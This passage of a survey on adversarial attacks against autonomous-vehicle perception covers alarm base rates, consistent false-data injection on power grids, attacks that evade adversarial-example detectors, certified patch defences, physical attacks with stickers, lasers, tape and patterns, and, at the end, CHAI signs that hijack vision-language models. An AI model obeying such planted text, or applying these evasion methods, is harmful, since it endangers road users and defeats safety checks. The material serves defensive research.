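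Holding is worthwhile only if h, the loss from waiting, is less than A · B / (A + B). The rule also assumes that h is fixed, which is not true for the pedestrian. At 30 km/h the car travels about four metres in half a second, so the loss from waiting is close to zero if the pedestrian is false and very large if the pedestrian is real.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a model to withhold an answer. In an ambiguous case the model cannot tell the labels apart, and in a novel case the input is unlike anything in its training data. They count adversarial examples as novel. Some systems use the model's own confidence score to decide whether to withhold an answer. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that this decision depends heavily on the quality of the score, so an attack that raises the score also makes the system less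 likely to withhold an answer.

### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Bayes' rule also applies to a plausibility check's alarms. Suppose a check flags 99% of attacked readings and 5% of good ones, and 10 readings in a million are attacked.

| | Readings | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 10 | 9.9 |
| Good | 999,990 | 49,999.5 |

Of about 50,009 alarms, 9.9 are real, or roughly one in 5,000. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only a tenth of a real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

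A laboratory test can hide this problem. If half the test images are attacked, about 95% of the same check's alarms are correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting the share of alarms that are correct, but warns that it is misleading if attacks are more common in the test than in the real world.

The classic treatment comes from intrusion detection, which searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a hypothetical small computer network that writes a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The paper also cites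 research on industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was false half the time.

Erbacher revisited the argument 22 years later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) and reported that machine learning detectors mostly had false alarm rates around 1 in 100, only slightly better than in Axelsson's time.

Axelsson was concerned with people who have to investigate every alarm, but a car can respond by itself. Responding to an alarm that is real once in 5,000 times makes sense if missing an attack is more than about 5,000 times as harmful as a needless response. That may be true if the response is to stay at 30 for another minute, but it is much less likely if the response is to brake hard. The check also reduces the share of attacked readings from one in 100,000 among all readings to about one in 9.5 million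 among those it passes.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the check runs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with fraud by phone and video, suggests checking only before important decisions, where attacks are more common. Suppose only 10,000 of the million sign readings would make the car speed up, and all ten attacks are among them. If the check runs only on those 10,000 readings, it raises about 500 false alarms and 9.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 50 is real.

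### What repeated alarms add

Another way to deal with false alarms is to wait for several alarms before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies with a waiting time, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

If errors were independent, waiting for repeated alarms would work very well. The odds of an attack start at 10 to 999,990, and each alarm would multiply them by 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8.

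| Alarms in a row | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 97% |

At twenty images a second, five alarms take a quarter of a second, but neighbouring images tend to share their errors. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from a cause, such as dirt on the lens, that persists for as long as the sign is in view. The chance that a good sign triggers an alarm on every image is then at least 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, however many images the car takes. The alarms can therefore raise the odds of an attack by a factor of at most 0.99 / 0.005 = 198, and even a hundred in a row would leave the probability at about one in 500.

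*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly errors repeat across a series of images. The study used photographs taken by a camera approaching German traffic signs, with rain, darkness, dirt and similar defects added by software. The model misread 7.89% of single images, and a majority vote over ten images was still wrong 3.69% of the time. If the errors had been independent at the same rate, the vote would have failed in fewer than one series in 1,000. The researchers attribute the difference to conditions that stay constant or change slowly during the approach.

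In tests, multiplying the error probabilities of single images, which is correct only if the errors are independent, gave far too confident estimates for the whole series. Using the worst single estimate avoided this but was much too cautious. The best method learned from complete series how often the combined answer was wrong, using inputs such as the share of images that agreed with it. An engineer should therefore measure the error rate of whole series instead of calculating it from single images.

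The errors above were ordinary ones. If a sticker makes the camera misread a sign from every distance, the last 99 of a hundred images repeat the first one's error and add almost no evidence about what the sign says. The next sign or the map gives the car more information.

### Rare true events and outdated priors

A strong prior leads a car to reject rare true readings along with the false ones. On the residential street, a car that never acts on a reading that has a 9% probability of being correct ignores all 950 correct readings of 80, which are the cases where the sign really does show an unexpected limit.

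Models also learn such priors from their training data. Kalita and Singh trained an image classifier with 2% of the usual pictures of birds and cats. It recognised these animals in 9% of test images, compared with 77% when it had all the pictures. Its answers for these animals also tended to stay the same when the researchers slightly rotated, blurred or brightened the images, so looking again would seldom have exposed the mistakes.

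A prior of exactly zero is the extreme case, because no evidence can raise it. A range check in effect assigns a zero prior to every value outside its range. If the check accepts only speed limits up to 130 and a country introduces a limit of 140, it rejects every correct reading of 140 until someone changes the range.

Priors also go out of date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a medical classifier used during an outbreak. The disease looks the same as before but is more common, so the classifier should now assign it a higher probability for the same symptoms. Kalita and Singh found a similar mismatch in eye scans, where drusen (small deposits under the retina) appeared in 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images. The models recognised 14% of the test cases. Correcting the prior, without retraining, raised the share to 53%.

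That correction used the true frequencies in the test set. A deployed system usually has to estimate them, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) treats this estimation as a separate problem. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, estimated frequencies brought less than half the improvement of the true ones, measured by the gap between the stability and accuracy of the models' answers.

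A fleet could update the prior for a street from its own readings. With the assumed numbers, cars read 80 there on about 0.1% of passes. If the town turns the street into a bypass with a limit of 80, the share jumps to 95%, and the fleet should raise the prior. But a sticker that works on 90% of passes produces almost the same jump. Axelsson described this risk for detectors that learn what is normal, which an attacker can gradually teach to accept an attack. Updating the prior from the road authority's records would avoid this risk, but the car would keep rejecting the correct limit until the update arrived.

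## Theory of checks against an attacker who knows them

A broken sensor's errors don't depend on what the other sensors read, so its reading usually disagrees with theirs and a consistency check can catch it. An attacker who knows the check looks for false readings that will pass it. The clearest demonstration comes from electricity grids, where control centres test meter readings against a physical model.

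### False readings that fit together

A control centre estimates the state of its grid, such as the voltages at its nodes, from meters spread across the network. It has more meters than unknowns, so the meters also check one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the standard linear model:

z = Hx + e

- z is the list of m meter readings.
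- x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the grid.
- H is a table of numbers that gives the reading each meter should show for any state of the grid. It follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.
- e is the list of small meter errors.

A computer finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings z. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. If the residual's length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the system raises an alarm.

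Suppose two metered lines carry 10 and 20 units of power into a junction, and a third meter measures the total, 30. The three meters give three readings for two unknowns, the flows in the two lines. If the first two readings do not add up to the third, the best fit spreads the mismatch evenly over the three meters, and the length of the residual is the mismatch divided by √3. If the meters have random errors with a standard deviation of one unit, a threshold of 1.96 on this length gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

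| Readings | Mismatch | Residual | Estimated flows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 and 20 | passes |
| 15, 20, 30 | 5 | 2.89 | 13.3 and 18.3 | alarm |
| 15, 20, 35 | 0 | 0 | 15 and 20 | passes |
| 13, 20, 30 | 3 | 1.73 | 12 and 19 | passes |

An attacker who raises only the first reading to 15 sets off the alarm. If the attacker also raises the total to 35, the readings pass the check, because accurate meters would show the same numbers if the first line carried 15 units.

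Liu and colleagues proved this for any grid that fits the linear model. The attacker picks an error c for the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. The best fit then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

In the example, c is (5, 0) and Hc is (5, 0, 5). The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so any threshold that flagged the false readings would also flag the original ones.

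The last row of the table shows a smaller attack that needs only one meter. The check has to tolerate some mismatch because real meters are imprecise, so an attacker can inject an error that keeps the mismatch within that tolerance. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in the journal version of the paper, analyse combinations of the two methods, which let an attacker inject errors even when they cannot carry out a perfectly consistent attack.

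Power engineers already had methods for dealing with several related bad readings. According to Liu and colleagues, these methods all used the same residual test to decide whether anything was wrong, so they missed the same errors as that test. An accident can also produce consistent errors. If a wrong scaling factor doubled all three readings to 20, 40 and 60, the check would pass them. Such a common-cause error passes by coincidence, whereas an attacker can calculate errors that will pass.

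### When extra sources stop an attacker

The check in the example still helps, because an attacker now needs two meters instead of one to cause a large undetected error. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable change. With three meters and two unknowns, any two meters are enough. For instance, an attacker who controls the first two can change the readings to 15, 15 and 30.

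Protecting the right meters closes this gap. If the attacker cannot tamper with two of the three meters, those two determine both flows, and any large change to the third creates a mismatch. Similarly, in larger grids, if the protected readings are enough to determine the whole state, any false state would require changing at least one of them.

An attacker on a large grid may need far fewer than m − n meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. Since it has about 300 unknowns, the formula guarantees success only to an attacker with more than 800 meters. But each unknown affects only a few meters, and in most cases 10 were enough to shift one chosen unknown by a chosen amount. Extra meters elsewhere in the grid do not prevent this. An engineer should therefore count how many sources bear on the specific quantity an attacker might want to falsify.

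The attack also requires knowledge of H, which changes whenever maintenance or a breakdown alters the grid. An attacker with an outdated plan might not know that the third meter includes the second line, and would then raise the second reading to 25, leave the total at 30, and set off the alarm. Liu and colleagues note that normally only control centres have the current configuration, and that many meters are in protected substations. They also note that their linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the damage, and that experienced operators might notice something odd. The theorem therefore establishes what the residual test cannot detect, but it doesn't show how easily someone could attack a real grid.

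In the street case, a second camera running the same model adds hardly any work for the attacker. If the second camera runs a different model, the added work depends on how differently the two models process the image.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how an attack on one model affects others, using digitally altered street scenes. They scored models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. An attack on one object detector cut its score from 30.2 to 0.18. The same images cut the score of a second model, which traces the outlines of objects, from 19.8 to 1.5. Both models used the same kind of backbone, the part of a network that extracts patterns from the image. An outline-tracing model with a different kind of backbone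 fell less, from 21.0 to 9.4, but still lost more than half its score even though the attack was not aimed at it.

Chen and colleagues point out that comparing two models can expose an attack even when both are fooled, if they make different mistakes. In one test, the attacked detector reported many more non-existent objects than the outline model did. An attacker who knows about the check would try to remove that difference by preparing the perturbation on both models together.

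### Detectors that learn to recognise attacks

Many proposed checks examine only the same image as the model. They look for statistical traces that attacks leave behind, in some cases with a second neural network trained on clean and attacked images. An attacker can get past such a detector with a longer calculation and doesn't need access to another sensor.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and showed that attackers who knew about the detector could evade all of them. Five methods made the model no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images. Six were significantly less effective than researchers had believed, even against attackers who did not know about the detector.

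An ordinary attack of the kind they used searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the size of the change to the clean image x. The function ℓ measures how far the model is from giving the wrong label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. To evade a detector, Carlini and Wagner replaced ℓ with a function that also measures how far the image is from passing the detector. The search then looks for an image that gets the wrong label and passes the detector.

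One of the detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a model that recognises the ten handwritten digits. It detected 98.5% of attacks by people unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, and the average size of the change they needed to make to an image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%. On small colour photographs, the detector increased the size of the required change by less than 5%. Attackers who did not have the trained detector could train a copy and transfer attacks from it to the original.

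Carlini and Wagner also found that the result depends heavily on the choice of the function ℓ. The most obvious choice often made a detector look much stronger than it was. When a developer's attack on a new detector fails, the reason may therefore be a poor choice of ℓ rather than a strong detector. In 2020, Tramèr and other researchers re-tested thirteen defences, again with attacks designed for each one.

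Work on patches mostly shows the same pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences and found that informed attackers could substantially bypass existing ones. Some defences held up better because they use a very complex model or random steps, which make the attacker's search difficult. Given the experience with poorly chosen functions, a better search might overcome that difficulty.

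Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, look for traits that a patch needs in order to work. Zmask searches for unusually strong responses inside the network, and Jedi for areas of the image with unusually dense, irregular detail. These traits seem a better basis for a check because, according to Zheng and colleagues, an attacker who removes them also weakens the patch. However, neither method was among the best against ordinary attacks that hide people from a detector. Average precision was 31 without a defence, 57 with Zmask, 59 with Jedi and 77 with the best method tested.

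### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Researchers had turned to detecting attacks because it seemed easier than classifying attacked inputs correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that the two tasks are closely linked, using an idea from error-correcting codes.

Suppose a sender sends every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect any one or two errors. If 110 arrives and only one bit is wrong, the receiver can also correct it by choosing the nearest valid message, 111.

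Tramèr applied this to images. Take a clean image and a detector that labels it correctly. The detector is robust at distance ε if, for every altered image within that distance, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Such a detector can serve as part of a classifier that always gives an answer:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

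This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. If the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2, the clean original lies within the search area and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted image. It might find a different one first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector accepts an image only with the right label. A detector that withstands changes of 8/255 per pixel therefore yields a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255.

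The classifier could not run in a car, because no known method can complete the search in step 2 in a reasonable time for a neural network. Practical detection could therefore still be much easier than practical classification. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because more computing power has not so far produced much more robust classifiers, and a shortage of training data seems to limit them more. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did. This argument rests on experience, however, and Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open.

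The proof also gives a way to judge claims about new detectors. Tramèr compared the results claimed for 14 published detectors with the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed 75% accuracy for their detector on changes of up to 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between two images. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance.

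Some papers gave only error rates, so Tramèr subtracted their sum from 100% to get a cautious estimate of accuracy. If a detector has a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19%, and the model it is attached to is wrong 5% of the time, the two together must be right in at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% of cases. The best classifier at half the distance was right in 10%. The same detector's test on handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace a 3 with an 8, which no detector could catch.

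Tramèr's main explanation for these claims is that most of the researchers tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as valid for all attacks. Methods with a mathematical guarantee do not have this problem, and their results fit the theorem well. A guaranteed detector reached 37% at 8/255, and a guaranteed classifier 39% at 4/255.

The theorem does not cover stickers, because it needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour), and patch size does not define one. If images A and B differ only by a small sticker in one corner, and B and C differ only by a small sticker in the opposite corner, then a single patch covering every difference between A and C would have to fill nearly the whole picture. The comparison with existing classifiers also applies only to checks that work from the image alone, since a check that uses a map has information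 those classifiers lack.

### A check with a proof

Tests against known attacks cannot settle how good a check is when an attacker can always look for a better attack. A proof can establish this for every attack that meets its assumptions. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a method with such a proof for patches. The method compares a model's answers to the same image with different parts covered up, and it returns a label instead of an alarm.

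Assume the attacker can put one square patch anywhere in the image, with any content, and knows everything about the model and the defence. The defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size. The defender chooses a set of masks, blank squares at fixed positions, so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

In the first round, a computer makes 36 copies of the image, each with a mask in a different place, and runs the model on all of them. If the image is clean, the answers normally agree, and the computer returns the shared answer. Suppose the model reads the stickered 30 sign as 80 in 34 copies, as 50 in one copy where the mask covers half the sticker, and as 30 in one where the mask covers the whole sticker.

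Because the answers differ, the computer starts a second round. For each minority answer in turn, it keeps that copy's mask in place and adds a second mask at each of the 36 positions. In the copy read as 50, part of the sticker is still visible. One of the second masks covers the sticker completely, and the model then reads 30. The answers differ again, so the computer discards 50. In the copy read as 30, the first mask already covers the sticker, and the model reads 30 wherever the second mask is. The computer therefore returns 30. If it had discarded every minority answer, it would have returned the majority answer.

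The proof rests on one condition. The model F must label the clean image x correctly with any two masks m₀ and m₁ from the set in place:

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁

Here y is the true label, and the symbol ⊙ means that the mask blanks out part of the image. If the condition holds, no permitted patch can lead to a wrong answer:

- The copies cannot all agree on a wrong label in the first round, because one mask covers the patch and restores the right one.
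- A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and breaks the agreement.
- A wrong majority answer cannot win by default. The right label would then be a minority answer, and it would pass the second round.

A researcher certifies an image by running the model on the clean version with every pair of masks. The researcher does not have to try any attacks, so the result does not depend on anyone's skill at designing them.

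The assumption about size determines the masks. If p is the side of the largest expected patch and s is the step from one mask to the next, the masks need a side of at least

m = p + s − 1

The main experiments used images 224 pixels wide, so a patch 32 pixels on a side covers about 2% of the image. With six mask positions in each direction, spaced 33 pixels apart, each mask must be 64 pixels on a side and covers about 8% of the image. If the real patch were 40 pixels on a side, it could stick out from under every mask, and the proof would no longer apply. Overestimating the patch size is less of a problem because it hardly affects accuracy on clean images, though it gradually reduces the number of images that researchers can certify.

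Xiang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their best undefended model classified 84.8% of clean images correctly.

| Largest patch, as share of the image | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The best method before *PatchCleanser* had a certified accuracy of 26.0% for a 2% patch. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still quotes *PatchCleanser*'s figures for that patch size. The guarantee weakens if the attacker has more freedom. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one 2% patch but 45.8% for two 1% patches with the same total area.

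A certified accuracy of 62.1% means that no permitted patch can cause an error on that share of the test images. The other images may also be safe, but the proof does not cover them. To certify an image, the researcher needs the clean version and its true label. A car has neither, so it cannot determine whether the guarantee covers the sign ahead. Traffic signs could also be harder to certify than photographs of dogs. In a close-up of a sign, a mask might cover the whole first digit, and the remaining "0" would not show whether the limit is 30 or 80. If the sticker itself hides the digit, masking cannot recover it.

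The method is also slow. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per image in the researchers' tests. A faster version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. A camera that takes twenty images a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the images or running the masked copies in parallel. An image that produces many different answers takes much longer because each of those answers requires a second round of masking, and in the worst case the model has to run about 1,300 times.

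When masked copies disagree, a related method, Minority Reports, only raises an alarm, which is easier to guarantee. In a test by Xiang and colleagues, it reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3%, but only with some loss of accuracy on clean images. When both methods were right on about 84% of clean images, both had a certified accuracy of around 60%. An attacker can also make Minority Reports raise an alarm every time, which is a serious problem if the car responds to alarms by stopping.

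PatchCleanser gives one label to a whole image, but a car must also locate the objects in it. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for object detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Against one type of patch attack on two detectors, the defences achieved an average precision of 69 to 71 in detecting people, compared with 32 and 44 without a defence. The best uncertified methods reached 86 to 87. These scores come from one particular attack, so they do not show how much precision either certified method can guarantee, and an attacker who knew the uncertified methods might lower their scores. ObjectSeeker must check the possible patch positions, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches, which Zheng and colleagues consider a significant barrier to wider use.

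## Laboratory and simulation experiments on physical attacks

*PatchCleanser*'s guarantee covers only patches of limited size. Researchers have also tested attacks that change the light on a scene, the sensor's lens or cover, the visual cues for distance, or the words on a sign. They ran most of these experiments in laboratories, in simulations or on short test drives, and they counted successes in different ways.

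### Stickers and printed surfaces

In the best-known experiment, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real American stop sign to make a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign. They made the stickers look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. Like Athalye and colleagues, they averaged over many views, but they also included photographs of real signs because simulated views can miss physical effects.

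To test the signs, the researchers first photographed each one from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They then fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 32 km/h, and ran the target model on every tenth video frame. They had built both target models themselves. One recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and had 95.7% accuracy.

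| Change to the sign | Model | Standing camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of an altered stop sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in abstract shapes | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Stickers in abstract shapes | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |
| Printed poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | American signs | 73.3% | not tested |

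An image counted as a success only if the model gave the exact label the attacker wanted, so these figures understate how often the model was wrong. On the right-turn sign, for instance, the model also mislabelled the four images that did not count as successes. Such errors can be just as dangerous as the one the attacker intended.

With the abstract stickers, the first model's confidence in the false speed limit averaged 0.62 and never exceeded 0.79. The second model's confidence averaged 0.90 when the attack worked, and reached 0.99. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have rejected every false reading from the first model but only 2 of the 12 from the second.

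The second model's output also depended on the viewing angle. At three metres, it classified the stop sign as a speed limit of 80 from straight ahead and from 30 degrees to the side, but classified it correctly from 15 degrees. A rate-of-change check could detect such a switch. From straight ahead, however, the model's output was 80 at every distance tested, so on some approaches the check would have little to detect.

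Eykholt and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and left transfer attacks as an open question. They also cropped the sign from each image by hand before classifying it. With partly random cropping, the success rate for the abstract stickers fell to about 70% for the first model and 60% for the second. A car has to find the sign itself with an object detector. Lu and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues then reported that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reviews this exchange and warns that what works on digital images often fails in the physical world.

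Work from 2025 and 2026 still deals with changes of viewpoint. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) exploited the problem by attacking with anamorphic patterns, which look as intended only from a particular viewpoint. Such a pattern could look harmless to most passers-by and still affect a car in the right position. The car's reading would change as it reached that position, and a rate-of-change check might detect this, though perhaps too late to be useful.

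Other researchers cover whole vehicles with a pattern so that detectors miss them. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, found that earlier patterns often failed when conditions changed. They attribute this partly to the simulators used to design the patterns, which simplify light and materials. They also point out that the usual calculation maximises average success, so a pattern can do well overall and still fail completely at certain distances or in certain light. Their method searches for the worst conditions and improves the pattern there. In physical tests, it lowered the detectors' average precision by a further 6.12% compared with the best earlier method. This figure does not measure how often detectors would miss a real car.

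### Projected, reflected and infrared light

An attacker who uses light does not have to touch the sign and can switch the light on for one car and off for the next, so a later inspection of the sign would find nothing wrong. *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (Laskov, 2026) mentions a counterpart to the street case, in which a flashlight makes a car's software read a 30 km/h sign as 80. Laskov found this attack in Gupta and Passerone's review of attacks on vehicle cameras.

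Drivers and passers-by cannot see infrared light, but many image sensors respond to it unless the manufacturer adds a filter. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) describes an attack that shines an infrared laser at a traffic sign so that the reflection changes what the camera records. The researchers tested it on four infrared-sensitive cameras and two common designs of sign-recognition software. They treated the software as a black box and searched for a suitable reflection by trial. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases in stationary indoor tests and at least 80.5% in outdoor tests with a moving vehicle. These rates do not apply to cameras that block infrared light.

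The same researchers tested a certified defence, and it certified a wrong answer in at least 33.5% of cases. It probably failed because a reflection can cover more of the sign than the patch such a defence allows for. The researchers then built a detector based on the physical properties of infrared laser reflections, and it caught 96% of the attacks.

A laser pointed at the camera can also create misleading patterns in the image. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks of this type needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time. Attacking a moving car is harder still, because the attacker has to keep the beam on a small target.

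Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light and help cars and drones detect people at night or in fog. heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked* reports that a University of Florida team showed other heat sources can mislead these cameras, without access to the camera itself. The weakness is in equalisation, the processing step that fits a wide range of temperatures into the limited shades of an image. A very hot object may take up so many of those shades that a pedestrian no longer stands out. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the system missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases, and the researchers created false obstacles with a 91% success rate. The effects lasted for minutes after the attack ended, so a check that repeats the detection after a brief wait would produce the same error.

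### Tape, scratches and other changes to the sensor

An attacker who alters the sensor can affect everything it records without preparing each sign along the route. In an early example, *Adversarial camera stickers*, researchers put a sticker with a pattern of dots on a camera's lens. The dots are hard for a person to notice in the camera's images.

At VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference held in August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack" on both cameras and lidar. According to Laskov (2026), *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, the attacker has to stick a particular tape over the sensor. This requires physical contact, but both sensors can be reached from outside the car, and Laskov doubts that owners often check them for tape. He gives no success rate. The attack's name suggests that the tape shifts the sensor's view rather than simply blocking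 it. If so, a check for a black or frozen image would miss the attack, but a comparison with a second, untaped sensor could expose it.

Damage can have a similar effect. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied small scratches on a lens that disturb a system's distance estimates when a bright light shines on them. An inspector could easily mistake such a scratch for ordinary wear. A stone chip might also disturb the estimates in the same way, which makes sabotage hard to distinguish from an accident.

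Some attacks on drones disturb a motion sensor. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) summarises work by Han and Kim on PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used autopilot programs. Both programs use the drone's gyroscope to correct its attitude many times a second, but they update its estimated position more slowly, with the help of GPS. A false gyroscope reading therefore changes the flight at once, while the position estimate shows nothing wrong until the next GPS updates arrive. Han and Kim trained a program to exploit this delay. It steered drones into a chosen area with a radius of 10 metres in more than 85% of attempts, and it evaded a modern anomaly detector. The attack also worked on real drones. However, Han and Kim assumed that the attacker can already inject false gyroscope readings and observe the drone from outside, so the 85% figure does not account for the difficulty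 of gaining that control.

### Patterns that falsify distance

A car that recognises an object correctly can still misjudge how far away it is. Many robots and vehicles estimate distance with a stereo camera, which consists of two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far its position differs between them. The distance Z then follows from

Z = f · B / d

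Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the two cameras, and d is the difference in position, called the disparity. The closer an object is, the larger its disparity.

The calculation works only if the software matches the right points. If f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres, a fence post 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels. If the posts are identical and appear 5 pixels apart, the software can easily match a post in one image with its neighbour in the other.

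| Match | Disparity | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour on one side | 10 pixels | 30 m |
| Correct post | 15 pixels | 20 m |
| Neighbour on the other side | 20 pixels | 15 m |
| Second neighbour on that side | 25 pixels | 12 m |

All four matches look equally good, so nothing in the two images tells the software which is right.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers there and at two Japanese universities tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models for this weakness and found it in all of them. A small pattern in the right place could cause the error. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, which was enough to trigger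 an automatic response such as braking.

The team used simulations and a real vehicle at the university's test site. The announcement gives no success rate and reports no tests in ordinary traffic. The paper is due at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, calls the weakness a safety problem because stripes and fences occur without any attacker. The weakness is also a common-cause error, since both cameras record the same repeating pattern. Radar would be a better check because it measures distance without matching image points. The team instead changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches.

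Estimating distance with a single camera is cheaper, but a model has to infer the distance from cues such as perspective. *π-Jack* describes an attack that manipulates perspective cues and increases the average distance error by more than 14 metres. The researchers did not need to know how the models worked internally. They showed the consequences for driving, including sudden braking and collisions, only in simulation.

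Lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return, so it does not depend on visual patterns. A mirror can redirect the pulse so that it never returns, or so that it returns late from another object and the sensor reports something in the wrong place. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors for such attacks in *Seeing is Deceiving*. Earlier attacks on lidar mostly required specially made objects or equipment that fires false laser pulses, so using mirrors is much cheaper.

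### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental robots and driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. Such a model can interpret situations that its designers did not foresee. It can also read text in the scene, which an attacker can exploit by holding up a sign.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading text in three tasks. In aerial tracking, a drone looks for a vehicle matching a description, such as a particular police department's patrol car, and the attacker puts writing on a civilian car. In driving, the model chooses an action such as braking or turning, and the attacker's sign suggests a dangerous one. In drone landing, the model chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof saying it is safe.

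The attacker cannot look inside the model but can send it test images, and knows its task and its designers' written instructions. A second language model proposes a list of short candidate phrases. An automatic search then chooses the phrase and colours that work best across a set of images.

The headline success rates are 95.5% for aerial tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for drone landing, and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* repeated them. The paper's detailed results differ somewhat, reaching at most 92.5% for tracking and 72.8% for landing. All of these figures come from digital tests, in which the researchers inserted the signs by computer into street photographs for the driving task and into simulator images for the two drone tasks.

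They also tested the finished signs on images not used in the search, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. The percentages show how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
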